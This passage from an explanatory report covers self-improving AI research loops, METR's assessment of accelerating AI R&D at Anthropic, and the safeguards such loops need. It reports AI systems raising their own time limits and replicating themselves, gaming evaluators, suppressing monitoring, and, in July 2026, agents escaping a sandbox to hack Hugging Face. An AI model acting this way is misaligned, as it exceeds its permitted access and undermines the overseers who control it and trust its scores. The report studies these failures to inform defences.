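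The tests with other models and benchmarks are better evidence that the agents had improved in general.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |

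The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was much weaker, and the gain of 4.5 points could be due to chance.

Two ablations tested the main parts of the method. In one, the original agent wrote every new version, and improved agents were never used to write new ones. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, which supports the idea that better coding agents also make better changes to themselves. In the other, the system kept no archive and always modified the latest agent that could still edit code, so one bad change held back every later version. This setup also did worse than the full system.

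The version without an archive is a weak baseline because it keeps changes that lower the score. A loop that reverted such changes, as autoresearch does, would have been a fairer test, and in the controlled experiments described earlier, such loops often did as well as an archive. The run itself provides some evidence that the archive helped, since the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two agents that scored lower than their parents, and a strict keep-or-revert rule would have discarded both.

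SWE-bench Verified is no longer a useful measure of leading models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI declared in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues had already considered it likely that models had seen problems in training. This can't fully explain the rise from 20% to 50%, because the starting agent used the same model, with the same training. But better tools may have helped the model apply fixes it had memorized as well as work out new ones, and the score doesn't distinguish the two.

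In a side experiment on reducing the agents' false statements, the loop also produced a candidate that scored well by defeating the check.

### Successors that change the search itself

Later systems relax some of the limits in the original design. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two. The first, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, chooses which agents to develop by rating each agent's whole clade (the agent and all its descendants), because an agent with a modest score may still produce excellent offspring. TTT-Discover similarly values a solution by its best direct offspring. The survey's second system, Live-SWE-Agent, builds and changes its own tools while it works on a software problem, without a separate search beforehand.

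Hyperagents lets agents edit the procedure that modifies them, which the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), this brought improvements in several domains, not only in programming.

*Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AEvo, in which a separate agent, called the meta-agent, edits the search procedure. The meta-agent reads the record of candidates, failures and costs, but doesn't propose candidates. It might change how the search chooses parents, for example, or add a filter for invalid programs. It also decides how many iterations to run before it reads the record again. Neither the meta-agent nor the agents that write candidates can see inside the evaluator or write scores.

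On two benchmarks, one for work in a computer terminal and one for abstract puzzles, AEvo scored on average 26% higher than the best of five rivals, which included the Darwin Gödel Machine. This gain is relative, so if a rival scored 40%, AEvo would score about 50%. On three optimization problems, AEvo matched or beat OpenEvolve, Hyperagents and two ordinary coding agents. These results come from three runs per method, with equal numbers of iterations. Methods can use very different amounts of compute for the same number of iterations, as the token counts for evolutionary search showed.

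### Three kinds of self-improvement

People use "self-improvement" for at least three different achievements. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes the code around a fixed model, and its performance still depends heavily on that model. In transfer tests, the same evolved agent solved 33.0% of the SWE-bench tasks with o3-mini and 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting agents rewrite the model's training code too, but left this for future work because of the cost.

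Another kind is making the next model faster to train, as AlphaEvolve did when it cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Such savings multiply, but it would take 69 of them in a row to halve the training time. Anthropic reports much larger gains from a test in which a model has to speed up code that trains a small language model. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, Claude Opus 4 made the code 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The code in such a test probably leaves far more room for improvement than Gemini's training code, which experts had already optimized.

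The third kind is training a more capable model, which means deciding what to train it on, which methods to try and which results to believe. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments but is still much worse at choosing goals. The failed research papers that Claude agents wrote in the study by Kirgis and colleagues are consistent with this.

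BeInCrypto also reports that Anthropic tested models' research judgment by cutting off records of work sessions just before a researcher took a wrong turn and asking a model for the next step. Mythos Preview chose a better step than the researcher 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. Because the test uses only moments when a person went wrong, these figures don't show that the model has better judgment than researchers in general.

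### METR's estimate for Anthropic

None of these results shows how much AI speeds up the development of new models overall. The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data, and on November 5 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

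METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

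METR's estimate depends on how it does the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. An earlier Anthropic technical document gave a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

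METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If so, and if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

For now, AI mostly assists researchers. METR found that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though staff described early signs that this may change. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats those estimates as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and a speed-up for one person doesn't mean an equal speed-up for the company.

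### What METR saw and what the public can see

METR had unusually broad access. Its list, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficient the training methods had become, computing budgets, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews with staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during this period and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

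In return for this access, Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including measures of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster and increase the risks that worry METR.

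Readers can therefore examine the index but have to trust METR on the rest. The team had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, and most project members changed their minds after seeing the internal data. That gives their judgment some weight, although they still disagree among themselves. METR also lists reasons the estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look like an acceleration.

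### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause.

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in the private version of the same document, called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models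 was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Early in November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones.

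The two positions are closer than they seem, because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress. METR's factor of two also uses a different baseline, the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had a faster sustained period before AI contributed much, doubling that average would not meet the threshold on observed progress alone.

### Why the speed-up might grow

Cotra explains why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two. If compute still contributes one unit and the total rises to four, algorithms must now contribute three units, triple what they did before.

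Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(research labor × computing power for experiments).

With the same computing power, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labor. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labor. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must now be speeding up research labor about tenfold. This is close to the employees' estimate of twelvefold, but the agreement could be a coincidence because the model is so simple and the polls are so weak.

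If AI is already doing this much, better models could speed up researchers further and so help them produce the next models sooner. Progress would keep accelerating only if each gain outweighed the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Suppose one step of progress takes 12 months. If each step takes two-thirds as long as the one before, the next takes 8 months and the one after that just over 5, and the total stays under 36 months however many steps follow. If each step instead takes a quarter longer than the last, the third already takes almost 19 months. Cotra says that naively extrapolating the current acceleration would lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year.

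### What might hold it back

The steps cannot keep getting shorter forever, so something must eventually slow the process, possibly a shortage of computing power for experiments. In the model above, 100 times as much research labor with the same computing power makes discovery only 10 times as fast. If every idea needs an experiment of a fixed size, and those experiments already use all the computing power, extra labor speeds up discovery even less.

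Small experiments cannot always replace large ones. The weak-to-strong method that worked on small models brought no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4, and Karpathy had to test autoresearch's discoveries on a larger model to learn whether they held up. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. More money can buy more computing power, but new data centers take time to build.

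Speeding up only part of the work also has limited value. According to BeInCrypto, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code to the company's software each day in the spring of 2026 as in 2024. Participants in a LessWrong discussion started by METR's Thomas Kwa considered why this might produce a much smaller gain in research. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and is now eight times as fast, the same work takes 1/2 + 1/16, or about 56%, of the original time, which makes the researcher about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding could only double the researcher's speed. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with some of his assumptions.

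Evaluation may be harder to speed up than either. The best models already solve most of the tasks in the benchmarks in Anthropic's index, so these benchmarks are becoming less useful for comparing new models. A loop that selects on such scores can also improve at checkable tasks without getting much better at choosing research directions, where Anthropic still finds large gaps.

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithms, data or computing power would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

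## What can go wrong when a loop has outside access

In 2024, when an experiment run by the first version of the AI Scientist exceeded its two-hour limit, the system raised the limit to four hours instead of speeding up the code. In another run, it added a command that made its script launch new copies of itself, which multiplied until a person stopped them. In a third case, it edited the code to save a copy of the model after every training update, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage.

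*The AI Scientist* (2024), the paper that introduced the system, attributes these events to minimal sandboxing (limits on what a program can reach). It recommends running the system in a container (a closed-off workspace on a computer), limiting its storage, and restricting its internet access to the database it searches for papers.

The same freedom sometimes helped. The developers had forgotten to create a results folder in one template, and the system found and fixed the mistake in every run that produced a paper. Adding a missing folder and raising a time limit are similar edits, and the setup didn't specify which the system was allowed to make. The developers recall in Dharna and colleagues that they could easily spot and patch attempts like raising the limit, but they wonder how people would oversee a more devious system.

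### Limits that an agent can edit

The AI Scientist could try to extend its time limit because the limit was in code that it could edit. The system described in *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), which runs studies with human participants, addresses this problem by letting its coding agent set its own time limit only up to a fixed ceiling.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) applies this principle to a whole discovery loop. The system searches for solutions to open problems and can also propose changes to its own prompts, tools and notes. A protected core contains the scoring, budget and archive, and it rejects any proposal that would change even one byte of its files. The core also keeps every earlier version of the system, so the operator can undo a bad change.

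These protections stop an agent from rewriting its evaluator, but not from exploiting a flaw already in it. Agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times during the project, usually within one iteration. Ganesan saw no attempt to escape a sandbox or read hidden test data, but did not search the records systematically for such attempts.

### How an archive spreads a flaw

The AI Scientist's longer time limit could affect only the paper it was working on. But in a loop with an archive, a candidate that gets around a limit and scores well can become a parent, and its offspring inherit the workaround along with the rest of the code.

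The Infinity Machine's rule for choosing parents shows how quickly this can happen. The chance of selection is proportional to

σ(10(*s* − *m*)) / (1 + *c*),

where *s* is the candidate's score, *m* is the average of the three highest scores in the archive and *c* is the candidate's number of offspring. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) rises from 0 to 1 as *x* increases. Suppose an archive holds three honest candidates when an exploit enters with a score of 0.90, and the exploit's first child then gets the same score.

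| Candidate | Score | Chance before the exploit | Chance once it enters | Chance once it has a child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | 0.50 | 37% | 15% | 5% |
| Honest B | 0.48 | 33% | 12% | 4% |
| Honest C | 0.46 | 30% | 11% | 3% |
| Exploit | 0.90 | – | 62% | 29% |
| Exploit's child | 0.90 | – | – | 59% |

Once the exploit has one child, its lineage supplies 88% of new parents. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, dividing by 1 + *c* favors candidates with few children, but here it helps the exploit's own child most. The transaction-scheduling exploit described earlier spread in much the same way.

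Written notes can spread a trick even faster, because an agent can read about it without building on the candidate that first used it. The Infinity Machine's notes therefore list the runs that support them, so the operator can trace a bad lesson to its source. If a change to the system's own prompts or tools raises its score by more than 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the core holds the change for a person to review. An exploit that raised the score by 0.2 would not trigger that review. Repairing the evaluator is also not enough if the old scores stay in the archive, because the loop would keep using them to choose parents.

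### Computing power and money

A loop can waste a lot of money without doing anything malicious. *Risks of AI scientists* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that can't tell a task is beyond them and so keep calling a tool that always fails. A person would probably give up, but an unattended loop needs a stopping rule, such as a maximum cost, a deadline or a limit on consecutive failures.

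Each of the Infinity Machine's agents can normally spend up to $4 on model calls. The core checks the agent's spending before every call, so an agent can exceed the limit by no more than the cost of one call. A second limit, for the whole session, prevents new agents from starting once it is reached. Model use for the project's first 14 problems cost about $171.

A limit on model calls doesn't cover other resources. In one of Ganesan's tasks, training a small language model, the model calls cost $9.47 and the chip time cost at least $25. The AI Scientist's terabyte of files would not have counted toward such a limit. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes another automated research system, which separately limits each experiment to 8 gigabytes of memory and, by default, 5 to 10 minutes.

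A relative limit can also let cost increases compound. The Infinity Machine accepts a change to itself only if the new version costs at most 1.5 times as much as the current one, so five accepted changes could raise the cost to 7.6 times the original. In practice, the core rejected the only change that reached this test because it cost too much.

A budget can't limit the use of resources that the operator doesn't know about. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* summarizes a study that METR published in May 2026 of AI models used inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorized deployments of themselves, for example to gain computing power. The finding concerns what models could do in companies that give them unusually broad access, and a loop in a closed container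 offers far fewer opportunities.

Agents also must not be able to disable the stopping rule. In a lawsuit described below, California's attorney general cites an October 2026 OpenAI report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

### Network access and the July 2026 break-in

A research agent may need the internet to install software or download data, but it rarely needs it while an experiment runs. AutoResearchClaw opens the connection for installation and downloads, then closes it before the experiment starts. While the connection is open, an agent can still install malicious software by mistake. The system in *Closing the empirical loop* checks each package's publisher, popularity and release history, and looks for names that slightly misspell well-known ones.

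The Infinity Machine's agents normally have no network access. When they get access to read about open problems, they still can't publish anything. Ganesan personally checked and posted every result. The restriction on publishing matters because an operator can restore an old version of the code but can't take back a message that someone has read.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment that the company had meant to isolate and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, not a discovery project. The tests required hacking skills, and some of the problems were impossible to solve. In most of the loops described so far, the model has no reason to look for security flaws, and in some it only returns code for another program to run.

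Mother Jones reports that about 1,200 agents worked together to get false solutions past an automated evaluator, and that the break-in became part of their research into how to exploit the evaluator. Many discovery loops also reward agents for satisfying an automated evaluator, and Anthropic's research agents kept finding new ways to exploit theirs. If such agents have strong hacking skills and a weak sandbox, they could look outside the sandbox for ways to raise their scores.

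According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, at least a week passed between the first problematic behavior and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. A discovery loop that runs unattended for days could also do much of its damage before anyone reads the logs. OpenAI has since promised more isolated test environments, stronger controls on agents and faster intervention.

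On July 28, METR set out how outside researchers could investigate such incidents. It wants AI companies to track them and to let independent researchers lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. An investigation should establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people, and whether particular training reinforced the behavior. To establish this, researchers would need to run the models, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. In its May study, METR documented 44 incidents at several companies in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

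OpenAI then invited three investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at the company, although METR had said a full investigation could take weeks or months. They could not read all the data by hand in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the break-in. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

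### Teams of agents

Several discovery systems divide their work among agents. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a team of agents can behave worse than a single agent that uses the same model (*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*). Most of the researchers work at Anthropic or in a training program for AI safety research.

The researchers designed 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with ethical behavior. Ten asked for a consulting proposal and were based on real cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. One, about raising a regional bank's profits, was based on a $355 million settlement over discriminatory lending. The other two tasks asked for software. One program had to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more readers, and the other had to decide which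 hospital patients to treat for sepsis when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

Language models graded the proposals for business value and how well they followed the principles Anthropic trains Claude to follow. The software scores came from running the programs on held-out data. The researchers ran each consulting task 15 times and each software task 50 times. The table shows how much higher or lower the teams scored than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

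| Task | Model | Business score | Ethics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | Claude Opus 4.1 | +0.550 | −0.483 |
| Consulting | Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News | Claude Opus 4.1 | +0.087 | −0.142 |
| News | Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | Claude Opus 4.1 | +0.163 | −0.154 |
| Sepsis | Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

Single agents refused the consulting tasks more often than teams did, and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score, but for Opus 4.1 this difference in refusals explains only about 22% of the gap in ethics scores on those tasks. Human raters who scored 74 proposals without knowing their source also rated teams lower on ethics, with an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

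The records suggest two causes. A manager agent split each task into parts, and constraints it didn't include in a part tended to disappear. Agents that worked on financial projections or web searches did not raise ethical concerns, but agents responsible for the whole proposal did. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as filters for unverified sources, while 37 of 50 teams used a language model alone.

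The other cause was that objections had little effect. Agents ignored emails from colleagues who raised concerns and then stopped writing to them. In one news run, an agent approved a colleague's plan that maximized misinformation, even though it had built a more balanced version itself.

Across 90 teams of 3 to 16 agents, changing the team's structure made little difference to the gap in ethics scores between teams and single agents. Adding reviews alone did not close the gap, but using a newer model nearly closed it on two of the three kinds of task. GPT-4.1 showed no consistent gap because single agents and teams both scored low on ethics. GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to follow instructions, such as the format for emails. The study therefore shows that a team can be less aligned than its members, but not that this is usually the case.

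It also tested business tasks that pit profit against ethics, not scientific discovery. But the first cause could easily arise in a laboratory. If one agent chooses compounds and another writes the robot's commands, a safety requirement given to the first may never reach the second. Repeating the requirement in every sub-task would be a sensible precaution. Shen and colleagues recommend testing teams of agents separately from the models they use.

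### Laboratories and dual-use experiments

The 2024 paper *The AI Scientist* warned that a system told to find interesting biological materials, with access to a laboratory run by robots, might create a dangerous virus or poison before anyone could intervene, even if its operator didn't intend it. A similar system asked for new and interesting software might write malware.

The risks described here come from warnings rather than reports of accidents. The laboratory projects in this report tested known drugs on cells and made a harmless fluorescent protein, and people supplied the materials. Tang and colleagues distinguish malicious use from unintended harm. A malicious user might divide a dangerous project into steps that each look innocent, so a filter that checks each request separately could allow all of them. Unintended harm can come from pursuing a legitimate goal, for instance if a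 system follows a correct procedure but doesn't account for a toxic by-product.

The score can also be wrong. In one of the Infinity Machine's three fully autonomous runs, an agent wrote a scoring program that ranked worse solutions above better ones, and none of the automatic checks detected the error. The task was mathematical, so the error harmed no one, but in a search for safer chemicals it would rank the most dangerous ones highest.

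Tang and colleagues recommend restricting what a system can do instead of relying on it to recognize every danger. The fusion team did this when it took the extra coils out of its network's control. Dharna and colleagues conclude more generally from that case that serious failures often come from assumptions too obvious for experts to write down. A list of forbidden actions is vulnerable to the same problem, because someone has to think of each danger in advance. A short list of permitted actions is safer, though it may rule out useful experiments.

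For the actions that remain, Tang and colleagues suggest trying them in a simulation first and having human experts approve any use of critical equipment. A system would start with well-understood, low-risk tasks and gain more freedom as it met safety targets. They concede that thorough checks slow the work. An hour of review would add little delay to experiments like Ginkgo's, which took 20 hours, but reviewers would still have to judge thousands of recipes or approve them in groups.

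### Safeguards before autonomy, or narrow loops?

Tang and colleagues argue that developers should put risk control ahead of greater autonomy. They want safety checks to cover a system's actions as well as its final answer, because the same action can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. For example, checking that a chemical formula is correct doesn't show what the robots released while making the chemical.

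One reply is that many discovery loops are too narrow to need this. A search for better packing rules has a fixed evaluator and produces a short program that people can read. Ganesan writes that the Infinity Machine's problems, in fields such as mathematics and astronomy, "carry little direct potential for harm". Tang and colleagues themselves say their analysis doesn't cover systems that have robust safety measures and enough expert knowledge.

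The reply is convincing when the loop's access is as narrow as its subject. A model can do little damage if it can change only one function and the result runs in a closed container. But a loop with a harmless subject can still have broad access. The AI Scientist was running small machine-learning experiments when it filled a disk and multiplied its own processes. A fixed evaluator doesn't guarantee limited access either, since FunSearch's programs found the correct answer in memory and altered it. Operators can therefore match the safeguards to what a loop can reach, with few for a short container run and many more for an agent with a network connection, a bank card or a robot.

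*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a more radical alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals in the world. The paper argues that such a system could provide many of AI's benefits without extreme risks, though it would still need protection against misuse. People could use its hypotheses, as they do Co-Scientist's, but they would have to run the experiments themselves and would lose much of the speed that makes an automated loop attractive.

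Loops that improve AI itself raise a further concern, because the AI systems they produce may be harder to control than the ones that made them. In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Cundy and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, point out that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. They also recommend that leading developers promptly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research.

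### Who answers for harm

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in. State Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). In the complaint, quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta argues that AI companies are responsible for developing their models safely, "like any business". On this view, OpenAI is responsible even though no employee ordered the attack.

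In its suit, California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about safety. It seeks to make the company install monitoring systems, secure its test environments and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state also wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, so the required changes and any lost profits would probably matter more.

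OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In a statement in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

OpenAI built the models, ran the test and controlled the environment, so there is no other obvious company to sue. Responsibility for a discovery loop may be harder to assign. With AlphaEvolve's commercial version, Google runs the search, but the customer supplies and runs the evaluator. Using an outside laboratory for experiments would add another party. If a candidate caused damage, each party could blame a decision made by another.

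Tang and colleagues would require developers to be certified and keep detailed records, and users to be trained and licensed, much as drivers are. Committees with expertise in AI safety would review autonomous research, as ethics boards review clinical studies. They acknowledge that enforcing such rules worldwide would be difficult. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* also considers existing legal and ethical frameworks poorly suited to these systems, and suggests that laboratories, journals and scientific societies decide which research tasks should not be automated.
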